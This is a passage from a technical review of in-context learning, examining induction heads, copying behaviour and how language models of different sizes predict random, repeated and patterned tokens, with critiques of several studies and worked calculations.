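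The remaining head matches patterns. Its prompt has lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model predicts the number, the head puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category, compared with about 25% if it spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines. It often skips a line that shares a word with the current one but belongs to a different category.

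These examples make the looser rule believable, but three hand-picked heads cannot show how much of in-context learning it explains. Calling them all "induction heads" also broadens the term. In repeated random text, the translation head put 85% of its attention on the right places but scored only 0.20 for copying what was there, on a scale from −1 to 1. The literal copying head scored 75% and 0.89 on the same two measures.

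The mechanism gives some reason to expect this range of behaviour. A head that looks up what followed similar text has more cases to draw on as the context grows, so it should lower the loss at later positions. If earlier layers give an English word and its French counterpart similar codes, the usual matching and copying steps would produce a translation. Olsson and colleagues could not confirm this from the weights of their large models.

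The final argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that nothing visible changes between small and large models. All models with more than one layer go through the phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same in-context learning score. If a different mechanism takes over at some size, these measurements don't detect it.

In the rival hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling, induction heads are only one of several kinds of heads that use the output of earlier heads, and the other kinds may form during the same phase change. Larger models have more heads and so more room for these other kinds, which above some size could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. This hypothesis and the induction-head hypothesis both predict a sudden gain at the same moment, so the timing is not evidence for one over the other.

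### What copying costs

Copying made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token of the *Harry Potter* paragraph before and after the phase change, and found that most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", which appears several times, became much easier to predict. But "Potter" became harder to predict in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now predicted it again.

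This passage is only an illustration, but any probability that copying adds to "Dursley" must come from other tokens, including "Potter", so copying hurts the prediction when "Potter" comes next. In ordinary text, the gains outweigh these losses, but in fresh noise, copying nearly always predicts the wrong token because a repeated token is rarely followed by the same token as before.

How much a model relies on copying depends on how reliable repeats were in its training text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text built from the word-pair statistics of English. They controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same successor followed it again. When 10% of the tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same successor followed at least 30% of the time,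 but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When the same successor followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common repeats were. A model trained on ordinary language learns to copy because copying helps it predict that text, and it keeps copying when given noise, where copying doesn't help.

Larger models may have some protection against false matches. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the token an induction head would copy, but lower its probability instead of raising it. They list these heads as an unexplained curiosity. If such heads become active when matches prove unreliable, they could reduce the loss that false matches add on fresh noise. That added loss is at most about a tenth of a nat per token even without them.

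### The same gain at every size

The gain was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.5. To check whether this similarity depended on their choice of positions, Olsson and colleagues measured the gain from various starting points to the end of the context, at token 8,192. The gain still varied only slightly with model size. Around token 100, the loss fell slightly faster in the smaller models.

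Olsson and colleagues found that larger models predict better than smaller ones at every position examined, but gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens, before there is much to copy. They suggest that larger models need less information from the context because they learned more about the world in training.

Kaplan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern two years earlier in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their power laws for loss by position had larger exponents for larger models, which they took as a sign that these models detect patterns from less context. At first sight, this conflicts with a constant gain of 0.4 nats. But a power law describes proportional change, and the same absolute drop is proportionally bigger when the loss is lower. Suppose that one model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats between token 50 and token 500, and a larger model's from 2.8 to 2.4.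 The first has fallen by 10%, which implies an exponent of 0.046, and the second by 14%, which implies 0.067. (These losses are invented, but any pair with the same drop and different starting levels behaves in this way.)

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that has no attention heads and instead carries a running summary of the text. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on early tokens but fell behind on later ones. This pattern would be expected if attention-based copying matters mainly late in the context, and it makes copying an even less likely source of the large models' early advantage.

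Kaplan and colleagues also trained some models on contexts of only eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones predicted the very earliest tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts, because they could devote all their capacity to those positions. A model's loss on early tokens therefore depends partly on the context length it was trained on, not only on its skill at finding patterns.

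None of this supports the claim that larger models copy better, but a constant score doesn't refute it either. Suppose copying helps with one token in ten, and on those tokens it cuts a small model's loss from 5 nats to 1 and a larger model's from 4.2 to 0.2. Both models save 4 nats on each of those tokens, or 0.4 nats per token across the whole text. Yet the larger model copies more reliably, giving the copied token a typical probability of 0.82, compared with 0.37 for the small one. This doesn't raise its score because it was already better at guessing those tokens without copying. Knowledge of English doesn't help a model guess random tokens, so the loss on the second pass through a repeated random sequence is a much cleaner test of whether copying improves with size.

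The score can also miss changes in copying within a single model. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they filled the context with 50 sequences of random tokens, averaging 18 tokens each, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one sequence and checked whether the model produced the six that had followed. The in-context learning score settled at about 0.5 nats after 1.85 billion training tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at around 15 billion.

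The strict scoring may exaggerate how sudden the improvement was. If the model must get all six tokens right, and each is independent, it succeeds 12% of the time at 70% accuracy per token and 74% of the time at 95%. Even so, copying from a long random context clearly improved a lot while the score for ordinary text stayed flat.

For fresh noise, the large models' advantage in the first ten tokens may matter more than copying. A model that needs fewer tokens to identify the type of text might also need fewer to identify noise, and could then stop predicting English sooner. Olsson et al. and Kaplan et al. measured loss by position only on ordinary text, so their results don't settle this.

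### When induction heads form

Size has little effect on when induction heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training updates before they form is roughly

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve it. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed formation points, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

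The formula is less reliable outside the settings it was derived from. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with contexts of 8,192 tokens. With these values, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 0.4 billion training tokens, well short of the 1 to 3 billion they report. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Aoyama and colleagues date the heads from when their scores start to rise. Aoyama and colleagues also used contexts of at most 2,048 tokens in these experiments.

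When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on ordinary text in pieces of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. But Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reports, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, that models easily learn induction from four-token contexts if the data is artificial. Induction heads presumably failed to form in Aoyama and colleagues' experiment because such short pieces of ordinary text rarely repeat anything.

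The heads appear suddenly, but no particular batch of training text seems to trigger them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the samples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked well when moved into the critical window, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in that window were masked.

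The set of induction heads also keeps changing after the phase change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models, each with about a billion active parameters, at ten points in training. The induction circuit was recognisable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, at about 6 billion tokens in one model and 20 to 23 billion in the others. These figures are upper limits, because the checkpoints are far apart and one model had none before 20 billion tokens. But when Xu listed the induction heads at that stage and again at the end of training, only about a third of the heads on either list were on both. Some strong early heads had stopped doing induction, and other heads had started late. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism could change even if the score stayed constant, and they considered their case stronger for the phase change than for the finished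 model.

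## Late 2022: larger models give random tokens higher likelihood

In December 2022, Xia and colleagues looked for text that small language models predict better than large ones do. Such text must exist, because a model's probabilities for all possible strings of a given length add up to one. Larger models give more probability to nearly everything people write, so they must give less to some other strings. The larger models also predicted random noise better, though it had seemed a good candidate for text that small models would favour.

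### The experiment

The models were six sizes of OPT, a family that Meta AI released openly, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. All six use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ mainly in size.

Xia and colleagues took subtitles that the models had not trained on and cut them to at most 100 tokens. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the tokens in each sequence with random ones, then measured the perplexity of each fully trained model. Perplexity largely fell as model size increased at every level of corruption, even when all the tokens were random. They plotted the results without listing values, saying only that perplexity was extremely high when most tokens were random. Changing the maximum length did not change the conclusion, and deleting, inserting or repeating tokens produced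 similar trends.

Xia and colleagues write that the copy-and-complete interpretation of Olsson and colleagues can explain the result, because larger models are better at following the distribution of the context, even when it is pure noise. They report no test of this explanation. A model could also follow the distribution without copying, by spreading its predictions more evenly across tokens when the context is random. And Olsson and colleagues had found about the same gain from context at every model size, so their work gives little reason to expect larger models to copy better.

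The results for the other kinds of corruption are weak evidence against the copying explanation. The trend with model size was similar whether the corruption repeated a stretch of text, which gives the model something to copy, or deleted tokens, which does not.

### How random were the tokens?

Xia and colleagues describe the replacements only as "randomly sampled tokens", which could mean uniform draws from the vocabulary or draws that favour common tokens. Their released code doesn't show which, because it includes the analysis of the results but not the part that ran the models.

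A remark in their appendix suggests that the tokens were not drawn uniformly. They say that even on fully random text, perplexity was much lower than the vocabulary size, which is about 50,000 for OPT. This is practically impossible if the draws are independent and uniform. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, and the model's probabilities for them add up to one, so the average probability is 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰. For the perplexity on a string to be half the vocabulary size, the model has to give that string 2¹⁰⁰ times the average probability. At most one string in 2¹⁰⁰ can get that much, so the chance of drawing one is below one in 10³⁰. This argument holds for any model, however well it copies.

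The simplest explanation is that the random tokens came from real text, so common tokens appeared more often. In English, the k-th most common word is roughly 1/k times as frequent as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. If the frequencies of 50,000 distinct tokens follow this law exactly, their entropy is about 7.6 nats, and a model that ignores the context and assigns each token its frequency as a probability has a perplexity of about 1,900. Drawing the replacements from a small set of tokens, or reusing the same stretch of noise within a sequence, would also bring perplexity below 50,000.

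Xia and colleagues interpret the low perplexity as a sign that larger models exploit random patterns. But if the tokens were drawn according to their frequencies, a model could reach a perplexity well below 50,000 using only what it learned in training.

### What copying could contribute

Suppose the draws were uniform after all. The entropy of the noise is then the same for every model, so any improvement with size is a fall in the KL term, the excess loss from predicting a distribution other than the noise distribution. Copying can account for very little of that fall, because repeats are rare in 100 uniform draws. About one sequence in ten contains any token twice, and copy-and-complete needs a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, which occurs in about two sequences in a million.

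Even if every chance repeat of a single token reduced the larger model's loss by 10 nats, its average loss would fall by only 0.01 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by 1%. Copying more cautiously would help even less, because a model that puts a weight of 0.9 on copying after each match loses only about 0.002 nats per token to false matches in sequences this short. Any larger improvement has to come from the language prior, either because the larger model starts with a flatter prediction or because it stops predicting English sooner.

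Giving up on English can produce a very large improvement at almost no cost. Imagine a model that treats each passage as English with probability 1 − ε and as uniform noise with probability ε. Its probability for a string x is

M(x) = (1 − ε) L(x) + ε U(x),

where L is the model's prediction for English and U is the uniform distribution. Since M(x) is at least ε U(x), the loss on the whole string exceeds that of a uniform guess by at most ln(1/ε). With ε at one in a million, this is 13.8 nats in total, or 0.14 nats per token over 100 tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 57,000. On ordinary text, the same precaution costs about a millionth of a nat for the entire passage.

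By comparison, a model that keeps predicting English and averages 14 nats on random tokens has a perplexity of 1.2 million. (The 14 is invented, but any loss far above 10.8 would illustrate the same thing.) Each random token would be about 3.2 nats more likely under the noise hypothesis than under the English one, so five tokens are enough to overcome million-to-one odds against noise. Real models don't calculate this explicitly, but the example shows how much a model can reduce its loss on noise without copying.

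The causes are harder to separate when tokens are drawn according to their frequency. Under Zipf's law, nearly 30% of the tokens near the end of a 100-token sequence have already appeared in it, compared with 0.2% for uniform draws. Copying the order of the tokens still doesn't help, but raising the probability of every token seen so far may, if the model's estimate of the frequencies is poor. A better estimate would bring the same benefit without copying. So the size trend on fully random text could combine better knowledge of token frequencies, quicker recognition of noise and some crude copying, and a single average perplexity is not enough to tell them apart.

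### Partly corrupted text and wrong answers

At the lower levels of corruption, larger models may simply be better at using the surviving English. The table shows how quickly corruption removes the material that ordinary prediction and copying depend on if each token is replaced independently.

| Tokens replaced | Original tokens directly preceded by another original | Repeated pairs that survive intact in both places |
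|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 41% |
| 40% | 60% | 13% |
| 60% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Copying a repeated phrase still works fairly often at 20% corruption, but almost never at 80%. Even at 80%, one in five surviving tokens directly follows another surviving token. The trend persists at that level, which is therefore easier to explain by knowledge of English than by copying.

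A larger model could also have a lower average perplexity while fitting the random tokens worse. Suppose that, on text with 60% random tokens, its loss is 0.5 nats lower on the original tokens and 0.3 nats higher on the random ones. Its average loss still falls by 0.02 nats. The result at 100% corruption doesn't rule this out at lower levels. When four tokens in five are still ordinary English, a better model should assign more probability to plausible English continuations, which leaves less for random tokens.

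Xia and colleagues also tested false answers, using 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two worked examples in each prompt. As models grew, perplexity fell on both the right and wrong options.

Wrong options can gain probability because they are usually well-formed answers. One question states that yesterday was April 30, 2021 and asks for today's date in a given format. The options include the correct 05/01/2021 and the incorrect 02/23/2021. A model that has learned to answer in this format will give more probability to both dates and less to strings that aren't dates. The worked examples show the format, so copying may well contribute. Accuracy depends on the gap between right and wrong options, and in the tasks that Xia and colleagues examined more closely, this gap widened only late in training, after the perplexity of both had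 fallen.

### Text that small models prefer

Xia and colleagues tried to write such text by hand and failed, so they generated it with the 125-million-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models. At each step, they subtracted the large model's probability for each token from the small model's. They discarded the tokens with negative results, rescaled the rest to sum to one and chose the next token from those. Each text began with the first five tokens of a real document and continued for 50 more.

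Perplexity on these texts rose with model size. The method nearly guarantees this for the two models that generated the texts, but it also held for the sizes in between, which weren't used to generate them, and for GPT-Neo, a separate model family trained on different data. The pattern was the same for continuations of 100 and 500 tokens.

The texts are mostly grammatical but make little sense. One continues the opening "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", and its narrator later goes to bed and is "still asleep in the middle of the night". Xia and colleagues call such content hallucinated, based on the examples they read. They conclude that small models already handle grammar well and that larger ones mainly add other kinds of knowledge.

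Xia and colleagues also scored the texts on snapshots saved during training. Perplexity kept falling for the smallest model, fell and then rose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and rose for the larger ones. They infer that every model first learns to favour fluent nonsense and that the larger ones later lower its probability. However, the early fall is visible only in the two smallest models. The first snapshots of the three largest were saved after about 8 billion training tokens, when those models may already have passed that stage.

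Xia and colleagues found no abrupt change in anything they tracked, although induction heads form abruptly. They may have missed the change, because the heads in Olsson and colleagues' models had formed by about 5 billion tokens, earlier than Xia and colleagues' first snapshots. They also scored the corrupted subtitles only on finished models, so we cannot tell from their data whether the fit to noise improved when copying appeared.

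Larger models can assign less probability to fluent nonsense and still predict random tokens better, because random text accounts for almost none of the total probability. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. At a perplexity of one million, each has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and all of them together have 10⁻¹³⁰. If perplexity falls to 100,000, each string becomes 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, but their total is still only 10⁻³⁰, so the probability left for other text barely changes.

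### Controls that would separate the causes

Three changes to the experiment would show whether copying has anything to do with the trend. Each makes the two explanations predict different results.

| Control | If better copying causes the trend | If giving up the language prior causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure loss at each position | Larger models gain mainly late in the text, where tokens recur | Larger models gain mainly in the first few tokens |
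| Never draw the same token twice | The trend disappears | The trend remains |
| Draw uniformly as well as by frequency | The trend nearly disappears with uniform draws | The trend remains, and no model averages below the vocabulary size |

Loss by position is especially informative because it includes the first token, where there is no context, so a difference between models there can only reflect the probabilities they assign before seeing any noise. At later positions, the shape of the curve depends on the training data. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained small transformers on artificial sources, including a biased coin. For the coin, the loss settled at the same value at every position, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one once the model has learned the bias. When the training data came from several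 sources, context helped by revealing which source was in use. Web text also comes from many sources, so the loss of a model trained on it can fall with position on fresh noise without any copying.

Drawing tokens without repeats hardly changes the noise if the draws are uniform. For 100 tokens out of 50,000, it lowers the entropy by about 0.001 nats per token. It would badly distort the frequencies in frequency-weighted draws, so it is suitable only for uniform ones.

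No published study appears to have run all three controls on models of different sizes. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested models on text sampled from the token frequencies of their training data, which is close to part of the design.

The closest thing to the uniform control is the compression test of Delétang and colleagues, in which larger Chinchilla models came nearer to the limit on random bytes. Completing earlier pairs cannot explain this, because random bytes have no order to copy. A cruder form of copying still could, because a model can narrow its guesses by favouring characters it has already seen. The method converts the bytes to an alphabet of 128 characters, and each character appears about 16 times in a chunk of 2,048. A curve of loss by position would help to settle this, but Delétang and colleagues show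 such curves only for text, images and audio. Size is also not the only influence, since Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, overshot the limit by twice as much as the Chinchilla model of the same size.

No one appears to have directly replicated the subtitle experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, either. In a related experiment, *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) gave seven models, mostly from 2024, prompts such as random characters. It measured how far their predictions were from uniform as they wrote about 500 tokens, on a scale from 0 (uniform) to 1 (all probability on one token). After random characters, three transformers with 27 to 70 billion parameters averaged 0.268. On ordinary prompts, the larger transformers' predictions were further from uniform than those of the transformers with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

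This does not clearly contradict what Xia and colleagues found, because the two studies measured largely different things. Hryszko scored the predictions models made while continuing their own output, whereas Xia and colleagues measured the likelihood of random text supplied to the models. Hryszko's figures are also hard to believe. The larger transformers averaged about 0.34 on ordinary prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means they were on average as uncertain as if they were choosing among more than 2,000 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that unsure could not write a coherent paragraph, so the measurement may be at fault.

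## 2022 to 2025: repeated and patterned random tokens

Language models that always choose the most probable next token tend to get stuck repeating one sentence. To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability a model gave each token on every pass. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The random sentences are repeated noise, so copy-and-complete predicts a large gain in probability from the second pass onwards.

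In all three sets, more than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. Their probabilities then rose with nearly every repeat until they levelled off, which Xu and colleagues call the self-reinforcement effect. The effect was weaker for sentences that started out improbable, including the random ones.

The way logits work may be enough to explain this difference. If copying adds 6 to the logit of the repeated token, a token that started at 3% rises to 93%, but one that started at 1 in 100,000 only reaches 0.4%. An ideal predictor would show the opposite pattern, because a repeated run of random words is much less likely to be a coincidence than a repeated run of common ones.

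Training can also remove the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a mixture of ordinary text and artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it for raising the probability of a repeated sentence. Afterwards, the probability of a repeated Wikipedia sentence fell with each repetition, while perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. Two models can therefore predict ordinary English about equally well and respond very differently to repetition.

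### Ten repeats of a random sentence

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, ran a similar test on 11 larger or more heavily trained models. Seven were OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and four were Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. They again used 1,000 sentences from each of three sources. The random sentences had 5 to 10 tokens, drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. After ten repeats, the average probability of a token in these sentences rose from nearly zero to nearly one.

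Yan and colleagues suggest that their random sentences gained more than those of Xu and colleagues because their models were larger or had more training data. They put the earlier model at 150 million parameters, but Xu and colleagues give 750 million. Its 16 layers account for only about 200 million of these, and most of the rest are presumably for its vocabulary of whole words. Either figure makes it larger than the smallest OPT model, and Yan and colleagues report strong self-reinforcement at every size, so training data is the more likely reason. The earlier model learned from about 100 million words, and its random sentences contained names such as "Manganiello" and "Magruder" that it had presumably rarely seen.

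Once the average probability is close to one for every model size, it is a poor measure for comparing them, because two models with the same average can differ greatly in perplexity. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.11 nats. If nine tokens in ten are certain and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average probability is still about 0.9, but the average loss is 1.15 nats.

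### Two fixed tokens among random ones

Yan and colleagues also tested how much of the sentence has to repeat. They kept some tokens of a random sentence in place and filled the other positions with new random tokens in each of 20 copies. They illustrate this with English words, using "Apple there is red", then "Apple logo is red", then "Apple juice is red".

When Yan and colleagues kept two neighbouring tokens, the average probability of the kept tokens rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few copies. When at least one random token separated the pair, it rose to about 0.2, however far apart the two were. They call this token co-occurrence reinforcement, meaning that the more often two tokens appear together in the context, the more the earlier one raises the probability of the later one. Keeping four tokens strengthened the effect, and even a single kept token became more probable.

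The 0.4 for neighbouring tokens is close to 0.5, the most that literal copying could average by matching only the previous token. The average covers both kept tokens, but a new random token always comes before the first, so matching the previous token helps only with the second.

For separated tokens, literal copying should not help, because neither token has the same predecessor from one copy to the next. Yet a probability of 0.2 is a large gain, with a loss of 1.6 nats compared with 10.4 for a uniform guess over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens. The models could be attending to what came a few tokens after the earlier "Apple", or they could be using the regular spacing, since all copies of a sentence have the same length. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

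Reinforcement was much stronger in larger models, especially for separated tokens. This is better evidence that copying improves with size than the loss on ordinary text, because knowledge of English hardly helps with random tokens. It also suggests that larger models gain most when the match is loose, which would help them with damaged repeats but not with fresh noise.

Yan and colleagues looked for the mechanism by stopping every position in the largest LLaMA model from attending to the position just before it. This cut the reinforcement of neighbouring tokens by a factor of ten. That fits the induction circuit, which starts with a previous-token head, but blocking this attention also disrupts anything else the model does with the preceding token.

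### Does word recurrence explain the effect of size?

Yan and colleagues trace reinforcement to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, split into passages of 1,024 tokens, they found that the more times a token had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. They infer that models learn this regularity, extend it to phrases and separated pairs, and capture it better as their size increases.

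The Wikipedia statistic is weak support for this, because it would rise even if earlier occurrences had no influence on later ones. In a text of independently drawn words, a word that makes up 5% of the text will have appeared about 50 times in the last 1,000 words, and one that makes up 0.1% about once. The first word is also 50 times as likely to come next, because it is more common. The statistic also counts single tokens, whereas the effect it is meant to explain concerns pairs.

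A training experiment gives better evidence that repeats are useful. Yan and colleagues trained three models of 267 million parameters to predict the last quarter of a Wikipedia passage from the rest. The first was given all of the preceding text, the second was given that text without the tokens that recur in the last quarter, and the third was given it without the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The second model had the highest loss, so using repetition helps a model predict Wikipedia text.

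None of this explains why larger models use repeats more. The three models were the same size, and the regularities in Wikipedia, which can explain why models learn to use repeats, are the same for a small model as for a large one. Perhaps separated pairs are a fainter signal in ordinary text, which takes more capacity to learn, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

### Rules written in arbitrary tokens

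Some patterns in random tokens involve no repeated pair. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, give an example where the rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the last. "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", so "4 8 5" should become "8 4". The model can't find the answer by looking up what followed "4" or "8", because neither appears in the earlier examples. It has to copy digits from the new input by position.

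They generated many such puzzles by combining up to 31 operations, such as reversing, shifting and repeating, on sequences of up to 32 tokens. A sixth of the puzzles had no operations, so a model that could only repeat its input would solve those and some of the very short ones. OpenAI's ada model, the smallest they tested, solved 39%. The next sizes up, babbage, curie and davinci, solved 50%, 54% and 60%. Later versions of davinci solved 69% and 75%, though this further rise probably came more from changes in training than from size.

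Mirchandani and colleagues then replaced the usual symbols with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The best davinci version's score fell from 75% to 58%, averaged over five random alphabets. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, 800 visual puzzles written as grids of digits, it solved 44 puzzles instead of 85. So the model could apply many of the rules to arbitrary tokens, but less reliably than to digits. They report results with random alphabets for this model only, so their results don't show whether the loss shrinks as models grow.

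### From random coin flips to a repeating pattern

With only two symbols, short sequences often repeat by chance, so copying has to rely on longer matches. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models sequences of heads and tails that followed a fixed pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, repeated. In that pattern, matching only the last flip fails after tails, which is followed equally often by heads and by tails. The last two flips determine the next one.

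They measured how much probability the model gave to continuations that fit the pattern. Of the 64 possible runs of six flips, only three fit. One GPT-3.5 version spread its probability over random-looking continuations when it had little context, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern as the sequence grew longer. When they instead asked a GPT-3.5 model whether a sequence was random, its answer changed in a similar way for nine different patterns.

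Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian model selection, in which the model acts on whichever hypothesis is currently most probable. Under the alternative, model averaging, the model weights the predictions of all hypotheses, and they expect its behaviour to change more gradually. But averaging can also produce a fairly sharp S-shaped curve, so the curve alone doesn't show which method the model uses. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over randomness. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000, they become even after about ten flips, and the probability of the pattern rises from 10% to 90% in just over six flips.

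By the same calculation, a repeat should be much easier to notice in random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token that repeats as expected multiplies the odds that the text is repeating by 50,000, so two such tokens are enough to overcome odds of a billion to one against it.

A model can generate text that looks random without predicting random text well. The GPT-3.5 models avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do when they make up coin flips. A model that assigns a 60% chance to the next flip differing from the last has an average loss of 0.714 nats per flip on a fair coin, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a uniform guess.

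The effect of size is unclear in these experiments. Earlier GPT models did not produce controllable random-looking flips, while open models with more than 50 billion parameters did. But the GPT versions also differed in training, so size may not be the cause.

### Copying across the Pythia models

Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, allows a cleaner comparison of sizes. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) showed each model a random sequence, some random filler and then the sequence again without its last token. A model passed if it gave the missing token the highest probability.

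In a harder version, the sequence consisted of ten tokens, a gap of random tokens, a cue and the target, in that order. When the sequence appeared again, the ten tokens and the cue were the same but the gap contained different tokens. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent over 1,000 examples, and the models include a small one from Meta's Llama family.

| Model | No gap | Gap of 5 tokens | Gap of 10 tokens |
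|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Pythia 70M | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 55.4 | 17.9 | 8.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 98.4 | 64.9 | 45.2 |
| Pythia 1B | 99.3 | 71.9 | 55.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 99.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 99.8 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 99.9 | 84.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 96.6 | 88.7 |

Exact copying improves greatly between 70 million and 410 million parameters, but from 410 million to 12 billion, accuracy rises by only 1.5 percentage points. Even if each failure added 10 nats of loss, that gain would be only 0.15 nats per copied token. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was, so the true gain in likelihood could be somewhat larger. Still, if OPT models behave like Pythia ones, better exact copying could explain much of a difference between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but little of a trend that continues to 175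 billion.

With gaps, the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter model falls from 99.9% to 70.7%, even though the cue comes directly before the target both times. A head that matches only one token would succeed whatever was in the gap, so the models evidently also rely on the tokens before the cue, as Redwood Research had found in a two-layer model. This should make them less prone to copying after accidental matches in fresh noise, because those matches are nearly always one token long.

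Accuracy with gaps keeps improving beyond 410 million parameters, but unevenly. The 2.8-billion-parameter model does best among the Pythias. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model beats all of them, so differences in training can outweigh a twelvefold difference in size.

### Rare tokens are harder to copy

The tokens in these tests were common English words. Niu and colleagues repeated the exact-copying test with tokens from different parts of the vocabulary. They did not have exact token frequencies, so they used each token's number in the vocabulary as a rough measure of its rarity. The usual method of building a vocabulary adds frequent character sequences first, so rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers.

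Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did worse on rarer tokens. In the largest, the correlation between accuracy and token number was −0.76. Accuracy declined in the same way in Llama models, with a sudden drop where their vocabulary switches to rare non-English tokens.

Niu and colleagues conclude that copying goes beyond memorised text but still depends on token statistics from training. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads as following a purely symbolic rule, "A was followed by B, so predict B again". That rule does not predict this dependence, because it should work equally well for any A and B.

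The result counts against treating the rule as exact, but it counts less against the idea that induction heads do the copying. A head compares and copies learned vectors, and a model has had few chances to learn a good vector for a rare token. Matching and copying could therefore both fail more often for rare tokens, even in a head that follows the rule.

Making models larger does not appear to solve the problem. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens was about the same across the Pythia models. During training, the gap was widest when copying first appeared, at around step 1,000, then narrowed and held steady. In the three Llama models without instruction training, the correlation weakened from −0.89 at 1 billion parameters to −0.63 at 8 billion. But a correlation measures how regular the decline is, not how steep, so this doesn't show that the larger model copied rare tokens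 better.

Tokens drawn uniformly from a large vocabulary are mostly rare, so repeated-noise tests that use common words probably overstate how well a model copies uniform noise after seeing it once.

Niu and colleagues also followed the 12-billion-parameter model through early training. The log probability of the correct token first declined, then jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, when copying appeared. We would expect this decline if the model was learning English and so giving less probability to random tokens. Copying then more than made up for the decline.

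### Low perplexity despite a failed copy

Perplexity can miss copying errors in long texts. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for transformers that have to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer copies some string correctly and with near certainty at every length, then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though its average loss on that string approaches zero as the length grows.

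A model that confidently copies strings of zeros will also confidently output zero for the last bit of a long string of zeros that ends in a one. As the string grows, a single token has less influence on the attention averages, so the model's outputs for this string and for an all-zero string become almost identical. If the loss on the last bit is 20 nats and the string has 1,000 bits, the error adds only 0.02 nats to the average loss.

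The dilution also affects induction heads. With the same scores, a head that puts 75% of its attention on the right position in a context of 1,000 tokens would put only 3% there in a context of 100,000.

The proof covers transformers that predict text from left to right and use most of the common position encodings, and it assumes that the model always writes its most probable token. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer trained on copying and, less regularly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem guarantees only that such strings exist, without showing that they are common, and a string of zeros ending in a one is not typical noise. A study of repeated noise can guard against the problem by reporting the share of tokens copied correctly alongside the average loss.

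## 2023 to 2024: wrong labels and false examples in the prompt

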